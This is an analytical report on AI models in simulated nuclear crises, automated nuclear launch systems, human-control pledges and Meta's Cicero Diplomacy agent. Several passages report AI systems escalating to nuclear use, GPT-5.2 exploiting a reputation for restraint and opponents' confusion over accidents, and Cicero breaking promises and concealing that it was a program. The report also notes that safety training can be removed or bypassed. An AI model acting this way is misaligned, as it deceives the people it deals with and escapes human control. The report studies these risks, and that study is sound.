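Payne reports two different results as 95 per cent, or 20 of the 21 games. The first is that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which includes announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. The second is that at least one side reached the level he labels tactical nuclear use.

Press coverage mixed up these results. King's College London's headline, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), refers to the first result, but a quotation from Payne on the same page refers to the second. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* describes 20 matches with at least one tactical detonation. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts tactical use at about 75 per cent of games, which is close to the average for individual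 players. Claude reached tactical use in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent.

"Tactical use" is also broader than it sounds, because Payne counts every action valued at 450 or more, including the threats at 850 and 950. A model could therefore fall into the category without firing a weapon.

Payne's totals also include actions that escalated by accident. Any action at 125 or above had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that moved it up by one to three options, so a threat at 350 could become a nuclear strike at 450 that nobody had ordered. Models therefore chose to use nuclear weapons in at most twenty games.

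Two of the three all-out nuclear wars resulted from accidents, and only Gemini chose one deliberately. GPT-5.2 chose 725 in one game and 950 in another, and accidents raised both to 1000, the top of the scale. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* takes its title from this ratio and questions how Payne designed and interpreted the accident rule. As part of his account of GPT-5.2's cunning, Payne presents its final strike in the first of these games as a surprise that exploited a reputation for restraint, but the model chose the 725 it had signalled, and the accident raised it to 1000.

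Nuclear use was common in games but much rarer among individual decisions, because a single move is enough for a game to count towards the percentage. Payne lists 28 actions at 450 or above that had a following turn. Even if both sides had also ended every game with such an action, the total would be 70, or about 11 per cent of all moves.

### What deadlines changed

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. If neither side had won outright by then, the one that held more territory won. The models had this information, and GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two groups.

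| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Median of its highest action in each game | 175 | 900 |
| Appearances in which it reached 450 or more | 17% | 100% |

In the race for minerals, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then chose a tactical nuclear strike and won. Claude, by contrast, won all six of its games against other models when there was no deadline but only two of six when there was one. It escalated about as much with a deadline as without one, and it lost all three deadline games to GPT-5.2, whose sudden escalation it had failed to predict.

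Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario. In two of the four deadline scenarios, the player's state or government also faced destruction, which alone could explain extreme choices. The minerals game is better evidence for the deadline's effect because its stakes were economic. Payne also writes that GPT-5.2 had held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, before he enforced a time limit. Those rounds are not among the nine games in the comparison, so they are suggestive but not conclusive.

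### A later test with newer models

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight models in August 2026, including GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini than Payne used. The benchmark consists of separate questions and does not replicate his games. In the 76 of its 151 scenarios that concern escalation, the model recommends one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers asked every question five times and shuffled the order of the options.

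The models chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of their answers on escalation, and Claude never chose it. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together made up 8 per cent of answers from ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, and 23 per cent from GLM, another Chinese model.

The figure of under 2 per cent is a share of answers, while the 95 per cent is a share of games, so the two can't be compared directly. Payne's games lasted nearly 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 30 moves between them. If each move had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of games would include it. Payne's wider definition of nuclear use may account for some of the remaining difference. His players also responded to each other's escalation and could see when they were losing, and a single question can't reproduce those conditions.

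The benchmark also found that answers varied between runs. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this for 42 per cent.

The models' choices also varied widely by country. They chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10 per cent when advising the United States, the lowest rate of any country. In the 2025 benchmark, by contrast, models often recommended more escalation for the United States than for China or Russia. The two tests used different models and questions, so a country bias found in one kind of decision may not appear in another. Some differences between countries may also be reasonable, because states have different nuclear policies. In a check of the models' written reasoning,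 a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

### How far to trust the games

A model may treat a simulated crisis as fiction and play a ruthless leader because that suits the story. Some of the reasoning in Payne's games supports this. Claude, playing a rising power, justified a bold move by noting that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". Claude appears to be following its brief here, which does not show what it would do if it believed lives were at risk.

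Rivera and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by telling the models that their actions would have real-world consequences and not mentioning a simulation. The models still escalated, although nobody can tell whether they treated the consequences as real. Rivera and colleagues also expect real users to give models goals and background, much as a scenario does. A model that cannot reliably distinguish an exercise from a real crisis might behave in the crisis as it did in the exercise.

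The list of options is a more serious problem for Payne's headline figure. Six of the 30 options are at 450 or above, so a player choosing at random would pick one of them in a fifth of its moves, and almost certainly at least once in 30 moves. Reaching that level in 20 of 21 games is therefore weak evidence that the models were unusually willing to use nuclear weapons. In the 2026 benchmark, two of the five options are nuclear, so random answers would be nuclear 40 per cent of the time. Even the most escalatory model chose a nuclear option only 23 per cent of the time.

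The models' refusal to concede is much further from chance. A random player would have chosen one of the eight concessions in more than a quarter of its moves, and the models never did. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous for their reputation. A simpler explanation is that under his rules a concession mostly helps the opponent win, because the side that chooses the lower action generally loses territory and the victory conditions don't reward compromise.

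Those rules also make nuclear war less damaging than it would be in reality. Under Payne's victory conditions, all-out nuclear war counts as mutual destruction only if both sides choose it on the same turn, so a side that launches alone can win. A threat to use strategic weapons also gains its full territorial value only after someone has reached the level of tactical use, which makes reaching that level more rewarding. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes decisive victories as rare and stalemates, pauses and bargaining as the most common outcomes, whereas most of Payne's games ended in a knockout.

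Jensen and colleagues checked whether their fixed menu had constrained the models' answers. They repeated a sample of questions from all parts of the 2026 benchmark with "None of the above" as an extra option. The models chose it in 19 per cent of the answers on escalation and usually proposed a mixture of the existing options, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Only one of the 40 alternatives they proposed across the whole sample had a nuclear element. The original menu therefore fairly represented most of the models' recommendations, but it left out conditional offers, which are a large part of real crisis diplomacy.

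Prompts also influence the results. In the first-strike scenario, Payne told the player that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another scenario that "all options must be considered" when a nation faced annihilation. In the 2026 benchmark, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear answers by 8 percentage points, and the rates of GPT-5.2 and GLM by about 4. The rates of the other five models did not change significantly.

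Payne replies that the prompts cannot fully explain the models' behaviour, because models with the same instructions behaved differently. In one alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. This is a good argument that the models have different tendencies, but it does not show how often any of them would use nuclear weapons outside these scenarios.

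### Human players as a comparison

Human leaders also make nuclear threats, as a columnist pointed out in *In Wargame Simulations, AI Models Keep Threatening to Nuke Each Other* (2026), and human players sometimes escalate in war games. A model's aggression counts against using it only if a person in the same position would have been more careful.

Some evidence suggests that people are more cautious than language models in simulated crises. Rivera and colleagues cite earlier war games in which human players took more cautious or de-escalatory actions than the models in their own study. They also cite Emery (2021), who found, well before language models played war games, that games with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use. Lamparth's experts were less aggressive than the models, but their game had no nuclear options.

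Neither Payne's study nor the 2026 benchmark has a human control group. A fair test would put experienced officials into Payne's games with the same menu of actions, deadlines and scoring. If they also refused every concession and used nuclear weapons before a deadline, the rules would be largely responsible for the models' behavior.

History can only partly substitute for that test. No state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but Payne notes that this record covers only about 80 years and some crises may have ended well through luck. His models did not express the horror that may have helped restrain human leaders. GPT-5.2 came closest to following a norm against nuclear use, since it described its strikes as limited to military targets and avoided population centres.

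### Whether training or instructions reduce escalation

The most direct evidence on how training affects these decisions comes from comparing GPT-4 with GPT-4-Base. Companies usually tune a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate its answers and it learns to produce the kind they prefer. In Rivera's neutral scenario, GPT-4-Base, which lacked this tuning, took about 20 nuclear actions per run, while the tuned GPT-4 took none. One of the base model's justifications was "We have it! Let's use it."

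This overstates what safety training achieves by itself. The same tuning also teaches a model to follow instructions, and a model without it may choose almost at random. Random choice among 27 actions would select each one about 4 per cent of the time, so it could partly explain a nuclear share of 7 per cent. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat had also been tuned, and both still used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues add that people can fairly easily remove safety training by training a model further, or bypass it with prompts.

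Payne thinks the same kind of training may explain GPT-5.2's restraint, though he cannot prove it from outside OpenAI. On his reading, training set a high threshold for escalation that a deadline could overcome. The training also seems to have affected what the model did once past that threshold, because GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out war.

Instructions to the model are another possible remedy. Rivera and colleagues write that prompts could have made their agents more or less prone to escalate, but they wanted to observe the models as supplied. The added sentences in the 2026 benchmark all increased the pressure on the decision-maker. Such wording can make some models more willing to recommend nuclear options, but this doesn't establish that telling a model to de-escalate would work equally well, especially near a deadline.

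### Models as advisers and as leaders

"No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He is concerned that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. When a person makes the decision, a bad recommendation causes harm only if that person accepts it, so the model's usual answer and its consistency matter most.

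The models' advice is inconsistent. An official who asks a question only once may be advised to make a nuclear threat that the same model would not have recommended a minute later. This matters because the first answer the officers in the Donovan war game received narrowed what they considered afterwards. A staff could reduce the risk by asking the question several times, shuffling the options and changing the name of the country, as the 2026 benchmark does. It could also remove any mention of a deadline and see whether the advice changes. If the advice becomes less aggressive, the commander should know that the time limit, not the enemy's behaviour, produced the more aggressive option.

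Advisers also predict what an opponent will do, and Payne's models were often good at this. Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points on a scale that runs to 1000. But the errors could come at the worst moment. On the last turn of one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might hide a real strategic strike, then predicted only a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2's move ended as all-out war. A human analyst who read only the forecast, and not Gemini's full reasoning, would have missed the warning.

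Even a hawkish model can be useful to an adviser's staff if they know its tendencies. They could use it to play the enemy in an exercise or to look for weaknesses in a plan that assumes the other side will back down. Payne sees simulation as the main benefit of this research, provided that people first establish where models do and do not behave like human leaders.

A model with the authority to act has to meet a much stricter standard, because nobody can discard its worst decision. Nuclear attacks made up only 0.21 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions in Rivera's neutral scenario, but they averaged more than one per run. Consistency is not enough to meet this standard either. In the 2026 benchmark, Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

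Two such leaders could also drive each other to escalate. In Payne's games, nuclear use usually led the opponent to escalate further, and the opponent could not tell an accident from a deliberate attack. A human leader might telephone to explain an accident. Payne's models could disclose one in a public statement, but some chose to exploit the confusion and appear more dangerous than they were.

Testing a model before giving it authority would help only if the tests included the conditions that change its behaviour. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six appearances, far less often than in the games with a deadline. A government that had tested it only without a deadline might have judged it safe to delegate to, and discovered the mistake in its first crisis with a deadline.

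## Automated nuclear launch

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system that could transfer the authority to launch nuclear weapons if the leadership stopped answering. Two American writers want the United States to have an equivalent. More recently, political scientists have tested whether automated launch would also make nuclear threats more effective. If it does, governments would have a second reason to build it.

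### From warning to launch

A nuclear response to an attack begins when satellites and radars detect something that may be a missile. Operators judge whether it is one and pass a warning to senior commanders, who brief the head of state or government. In the United States, the president alone may order the use of nuclear weapons. The order then goes to crews in bunkers, submarines and aircraft, who check that it is genuine before they fire. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast takes much less. A president might therefore have only a few minutes to decide.

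Automation helps mainly at the start of this chain. US early-warning systems detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, but people still interpret the results, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software to reduce false missile tracks by examining an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or spot readings that suggest a faulty sensor. Agahi considers spotting faulty sensors especially valuable because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

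The US military also uses AI at later stages. In March 2026 the head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission. Daryl Kimball quotes him in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) and warns that working faster could weaken oversight of both nuclear plans and the final decision.

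Real attacks are so rare that almost every warning is false, and better software cannot remove this difficulty. Suppose a system gives one false warning every ten years, and a real attack happens once in 1,000 years. There would be 100 false warnings for each real one. If new software removed 90 per cent of the false warnings, there would still be ten for each real one. Somebody has to judge whether an attack is plausible at that moment, and Agahi doubts that AI systems have the political and military context to do so.

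### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the key officer on duty, believed the computer was wrong and did not report an attack to his superiors. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

Petrov used knowledge that the system lacked. The computer showed five missiles, and he later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with so few. He also knew that the system was new and that ground radar had not confirmed the launch. An engineer could have programmed the same reasoning, for example by making the system wait for the radar, but would have had to foresee this kind of error. Petrov was able to doubt the warning without having foreseen it.

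*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) says that a report from Petrov could have led Soviet leaders to order immediate retaliation. But they might have doubted the warning and held back. The case shows the value of having a person at a point where the system can be wrong, though it doesn't show that people are reliable, since a different officer might have passed the warning on. Automation bias could make this safeguard less valuable, because an officer in Petrov's position today might simply trust the machine.

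### Perimeter

The Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, was not designed to respond to a warning like the one Petrov saw. It worked in four steps:

1. Someone activated it.
2. A network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion.
3. If the sensors detected one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership.
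4. If the link was dead, the system treated the leaders as dead too and transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

Perimeter therefore automatically delegated launch authority, but a person still had to decide whether to fire. That person would have ranked much lower than the leaders who normally make the decision, and would probably have known little beyond the fact that Moscow was not answering. Schwartz and Horowitz call the system semi-autonomous and write that it may still be active in some form.

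Perimeter was harder to set off by mistake than a system that acts on early warning, because it waited for a nuclear explosion. A false satellite reading would not have triggered it, but a nuclear accident during a communications failure might have, with only the official in the bunker left to prevent a launch. That official would have had less reason for doubt than Petrov, who received his warning before anything had happened, because instruments would have shown that a nuclear weapon had already exploded.

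In principle, a system like this can also make leaders more cautious. If they are confident that their forces will retaliate even if they are killed, they can wait to find out whether a warning is real. Without that confidence, they may feel they have to launch before the first missile lands.

### The proposal for an American equivalent

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks in 2019 that the United States needs its own dead hand because new weapons are making warning times too short for a president to respond. They warned that hypersonic missiles, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones might destroy the president or the communications network before an order could go out. An enemy who expected this might believe it could attack without retaliation.

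Lowther and McGiffin therefore propose that the government decide its responses in advance and let an AI-based system detect the attack and direct the forces. A president would make the important choices in peacetime, with time to think and take advice. An enemy would know that killing the president would not prevent retaliation, so it would be less likely to attack. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe the system's purpose as deterring a nuclear attack on Washington, which is defensive, like Perimeter's.

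The problem Lowther and McGiffin describe is real, but automation solves only part of it. A faster decision does not help if sensors fail to detect a stealthy missile. Retaliation doesn't have to be fast as long as some weapons survive, which is why the United States keeps nuclear missiles on submarines. Retaliation does require a living person with the authority to order it and a way to send the order. A longer line of successors and better-protected communications would help with both, without letting a machine launch weapons. The proposal makes most sense if an attack could eliminate every successor and every communications link at once.

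The trigger also matters. A system that waited for explosions, as Perimeter did, would avoid most false alarms, but it could not launch missiles before the enemy destroyed them in their silos. A system that launched on warning could launch them in time, but it would have treated the events of 1983 as an attack.

Schwartz and Horowitz report that nearly all scholars, including those relatively optimistic about automation, see substantial risk in removing people from the decision to launch. Machine-learning systems are opaque, and engineers have no data from real nuclear wars to train them on. Hackers might try to trigger a launch or prevent one. Automated systems can also act so fast that a small fault becomes a disaster before anyone can intervene. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but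 even one nuclear weapon would do some permanent damage.

### Automation as a threat

A state might also automate its nuclear weapons to frighten others. A leader's threat against another nuclear power is weak because both sides know that carrying it out would bring devastating retaliation. If the target ignores the threat, the leader has every reason not to act.

Strategists compare a nuclear standoff to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. An automated launch system could put the same pressure on an adversary to back down. It would launch when its conditions were met, even if this was suicidal, because nobody had programmed it to consider the consequences.

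A small change in the target's beliefs can determine whether a nuclear threat succeeds. Suppose the target would lose 50 units in a nuclear strike and 1 unit by giving in. It gives in if it believes the probability of a launch is above 2 per cent, because its expected loss from defiance is then greater than 1. If it believes that a human leader would launch with a probability of 1 per cent, its expected loss from defiance is 0.5, so it defies the threat. If automation raises its estimate to 3 per cent, the expected loss is 1.5, so it gives in, even though a launch is still very unlikely.

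The state making the threat takes a risk too. If its system has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false launch each year, the chance over 30 years is about 3 per cent. If that state would also lose 50 units to retaliation for a false launch, its expected loss is about 1.5 units, more than the 1 unit it gained in the crisis. If three states had such systems, the chance of at least one false launch in 30 years would be nearly 9 per cent. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real rate.

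A leader could reduce the risk by turning the system on only for a crisis. If the yearly rate stayed the same, the risk over a single month would be less than 0.01 per cent, which makes automation look low-risk to a leader who wants a quick victory. But the rate would rise in a crisis, because both sides move aircraft and missiles around, which would give the system more events to misread and leave people less time to correct it.

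An automated launch system that is hard to override makes the threat of launch more credible, because a target that expects the leader to override the system may ignore the threat. But it also makes a false launch harder to stop, or impossible to stop if nobody can override the system.

### An experiment with British MPs and citizens

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three survey experiments. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, AI systems launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft.

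Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line and said whether they would support crossing it. The table shows how the automated threat changed their answers.

| | 800 citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | About 39% for both threats |
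| Support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of the others. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected the automated threat to increase support for military spending and reduce support for nuclear disarmament, but it did neither. They think any nuclear threat may already push these opinions close to their limits.

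The second experiment left out a sentence telling people that a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. People still found the automated threat more credible, but the fall in support for crossing the line was no longer statistically significant. This result fits the idea that a possible override weakens the commitment, although the experiment did not test overrides directly.

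The result for MPs is the most relevant to policy and the hardest to explain. They were less willing to cross the line under the automated threat but did not think a launch was more likely, so the commitment theory cannot explain the change. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when a computer was involved and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. MPs might also find it easier to justify backing down to voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

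Each citizen read only one version of the threat, but because there were so few MPs, each of them read both, in random order. Seeing both may have led some MPs to give different answers simply because the versions differed. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that supports this design, but a nine-point difference among 117 MPs is only about ten people.

The answers also fit poorly with a simple expected-loss calculation. If a nuclear strike counts as a loss of 50 and defending the ally is worth 1, the 39 per cent chance that MPs gave would make backing down the obvious choice under either threat. Yet between 42 and 47 per cent of the citizens in the first experiment supported crossing the line. They may have valued defending a NATO ally at far more than one-fiftieth of the harm from a nuclear strike, or thought Putin was probably bluffing. If so, automation would affect only people who were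 already close to changing their minds.

Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on, but a real government might not know, which could change its decision. With the figures from the earlier calculation, a target that puts the chance of launch at 3 per cent with the system on and 1 per cent with it off should yield only if it thinks the system is more likely to be on than off. A survey also involves no allies, no negotiations and no real danger. The experiments are therefore better evidence that automation might tempt a leader than that it would work.

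### Pledges of human control

Several nuclear powers have publicly promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. Schwartz and Horowitz write that Britain and France have also made some form of public commitment. They do not include Russia, which is one reason they chose it for their scenario.

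The UN General Assembly addressed the issue more broadly in late 2025. Its resolution 80/23 deals with the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications, which covers the whole chain from warning to launch. The main nuclear powers did not support it, even though such resolutions are not binding. Its broader scope is probably part of the reason. These governments can easily promise that a person will make the final decision, because they want to keep that decision anyway. But rules for the rest of the chain could restrict software they already use, such as the tools that Strategic Command calls integral to its work.

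Those hoping for a firmer agreement then looked to the November 2026 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that he expected the United States and China to discuss how to keep human judgement in command of advanced AI. The two countries had also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

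Presidents Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is more general: Xi wanted the two countries to communicate better so that AI always remains under human control. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed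 to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

Trump, Xi and Putin also issued a joint declaration on 19 November. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date and announced no arms control talks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. The reported terms do not commit Russia to human control over a launch.

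The summit produced an oral understanding between the United States and China, known mainly from one minister's television interview. It covers more than the 2024 statement, since it applies to military action in general, but its wording is weaker. Neither Perimeter nor the system in the Estonian scenario would clearly break the rule as Bessent described it. A human was "involved" in Perimeter, because an official in a bunker would have fired the missiles, and Putin would be involved in the Estonian scenario, because he gives the order to turn the system on.

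### What human control would require

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The earlier cases suggest what some of these could be:

- No launch happens unless an authorised person orders it, so that silence or a broken link never counts as consent.
- No software can send a launch order by itself, and a physical barrier separates warning systems from launch systems.
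- The person who decides sees evidence from at least two kinds of sensor, including some that the same AI has not filtered.
- Operators practise with false alarms and face no punishment for doubting a warning that turns out to be real.
- The government decides in advance who takes over if the leader dies, and no machine chooses that person.

The first and last of these would rule out Perimeter. The third is needed because, as in targeting, software can shape a decision before a person makes it.

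Outsiders would find most of these safeguards very difficult to verify. Arms control treaties have usually limited things that inspectors can count, such as missiles and launchers, and even New START, the last treaty limiting the US and Russian arsenals, expired in 2026. Software is much harder to inspect because a government could show inspectors one version and install another the next day. The government would also have strong reasons to refuse inspections, since anyone who learned exactly how a launch order travels might learn how to block it.

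Partial checks are possible. Governments could publish their launch procedures, invite observers to exercises or demonstrate that a launch console needs two people to operate it. They could also use the planned US-China channel to explain a false alarm before the other side reacted. None of this would rule out a hidden automatic system.

A government that wants only to deter an attack has a reason to follow most of these rules even without inspections, because a mistaken launch would probably destroy its own country too. But a leader who hopes to win a crisis by frightening an opponent has a reason to turn the safeguards off and let everyone know.

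## Cicero and later AI negotiators

A leader might automate a nuclear launch to make a threat believable. Diplomats also need other governments to believe their promises, even though nobody can force a state to keep them. AI researchers have studied this problem for decades through the board game Diplomacy. In 2022, Meta announced Cicero, the first program to play the full game at a human level.

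### Why Diplomacy tests negotiation

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. Of the 75 regions on the map, 34 are supply centres, which let a player keep armies and fleets. A player who holds 18 centres wins outright.

*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) explains how a turn works. Players first talk privately in pairs, and then all submit their orders at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, and a fleet can carry an army across the sea. If two sides have equal support, nobody moves. A player therefore makes little progress alone and has to ask rivals for help.

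In an example from *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), England tells Germany that it can take St Petersburg from Russia if it first moves to Sweden, and promises support. Germany has to judge whether England will keep this promise, since the game's rules allow any lie and no agreement is binding. Alliances are useful, but only one player can win outright, so each ally eventually has a reason to break the alliance.

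Most games end without an outright winner. In Cicero's games, play stopped after eight game years, and each player's share of the points was proportional to the square of the number of centres they held. A player with ten centres scored four times as much as one with five.

### How Cicero planned and wrote

Cicero joined a planning program to a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The model learned from internet text and then from the messages in more than 40,000 online games. Meta's *CICERO* (2022) describes four steps:

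1. Cicero used the board and its conversations to predict what every player would do.
2. It refined these predictions by planning, then settled on an intent, meaning the orders it planned to give and the orders it wanted its partner to give.
3. The language model wrote several possible messages that fitted the intent.
4. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the intent or would harm Cicero's position.

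The planning was necessary because a program that only imitates people is easy to trick. Suppose a player thanks the program for agreeing to move its army out of Paris when it never agreed. In the training games, people usually sent such messages after a real agreement, so an imitator might move the army out and get nothing in return.

Cicero's planning method, piKL, balances human habits against the value of each move. In its simplest form, the rule is:

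**probability of a move ∝ how often people play it × exp(value / λ)**

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp is the exponential function. The value is the score the player can expect after the move. Lambda (λ) sets how closely the rule follows human habits. Suppose people choose a familiar move with a value of 0 80 per cent of the time, and a better move with a value of 1 the other 20 per cent. The familiar move has a weight of 0.8 × exp(0) = 0.8, whatever lambda is.

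| λ | Weight of the better move | Chance of playing the better move |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 × exp(0.1) = 0.22 | 22% |
| 1 | 0.2 × exp(1) = 0.54 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 × exp(10) = about 4,400 | Over 99.9% |

The program plays almost as people do when lambda is large, but when lambda is small it nearly always takes the better move, even though people rarely choose it.

Real scores ran from 0 to 1, so Cicero needed smaller lambdas, initially from 0.001 to 0.3. It used the whole range to predict other players, because some people stick closely to habit and to what they have said, while others look for the best move. It also made a separate calculation for each opponent, since France should not be able to react to a secret conversation between Italy and Austria.

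The researchers had evidence that staying close to human play mattered. When they trained a program only by self-play, as AlphaZero was trained, for a version of Diplomacy without messages, it did badly with human players, probably because it had learned conventions that people do not share.

Cicero chose the partner's half of the intent from the moves the partner might plausibly make, picking the one that helped Cicero most. Its proposals therefore had to make some sense to the partner.

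Cicero relied heavily on its filters, since it sent an average of 128 messages a game and one absurd message could lose an ally. One group of 16 classifiers rejected 53 per cent of the messages they checked in the tournament games. Another filter rejected any message that made Cicero's planned move seem less likely. A third ranked eight possible messages when the choice mattered and dropped the worst three, partly to avoid revealing Cicero's plans.

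### The result in 40 games

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (2022), the main paper on the project, reports that Cicero scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game. Its lead in territory was smaller, because points depend on the square of the number of supply centres a player holds. A player can double a rival's score with about 1.4 times as many centres.

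Meta also reported that people often preferred to work with Cicero over other human players, but these people didn't know Cicero was a program. The score alone also doesn't show whether Cicero won games because of its messages or its moves.

### Whether Cicero deceived its partners

Peter Park and colleagues used Cicero as an example in a survey of AI deception, while Meta presented it as an agent that cooperates with people. The dispute is partly about what counts as deception. *Large Language Models in Politics and Democracy* (Aoki, 2024) cites the survey as a warning about fraud, loss of control and unstable international relations.

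If deception means stating one plan while holding another, Cicero's design worked against it. The planner gave the language model only one intended move, to keep words and actions consistent. In preparing the data used to link messages with moves, the researchers also removed the 5 per cent of turns that looked most dishonest. But the consistency filter caught only 65 per cent of the mismatches in a small test, and Meta published an example in which Cicero contradicted itself.

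Cicero kept revising its plans, so it could send a promise that was accurate at the time and break it when it submitted its orders. When it chose those orders, it added a small bonus to moves that fitted human play and the conversation so far, equal to 0.003 times the natural logarithm of the move's predicted probability.

Suppose the conversation makes a promised move look 100 times as likely as an attack on the ally. The promised move then gets an advantage of 0.003 × ln(100), or about 0.014. An average player's share of the points is one-seventh, or about 0.143, so Cicero would break the promise for an expected gain of about a tenth of that share. The network that estimated these gains didn't take the messages as input either, so its estimates could reflect an attack on the board but not the promise that the attack broke.

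Cicero also withheld information by design. Brown and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where players shouldn't announce their move in advance. Few diplomats would call such withholding deceptive, since keeping a fallback position secret isn't lying.

The clearest deception was the researchers' decision not to tell people that one of their opponents was a program. They wanted to see whether it could pass as human, and feared that people would treat it differently if they knew. In earlier games without messages, some players had tried to identify the program so that they could attack it. The website did tell its users that it took part in AI research. After the experiments, the team informed everyone who had played and asked for permission to publish their conversations.

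Wongkamjan and colleagues later measured broken promises directly. They ran 24 games in which people filled 69 of the 168 places and copies of Cicero filled the rest. The people in these games knew that a program was taking part.

| | Cicero to people | People to people | People to Cicero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that broke a commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Messages the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% | Not measured |
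| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% | 8.6% |

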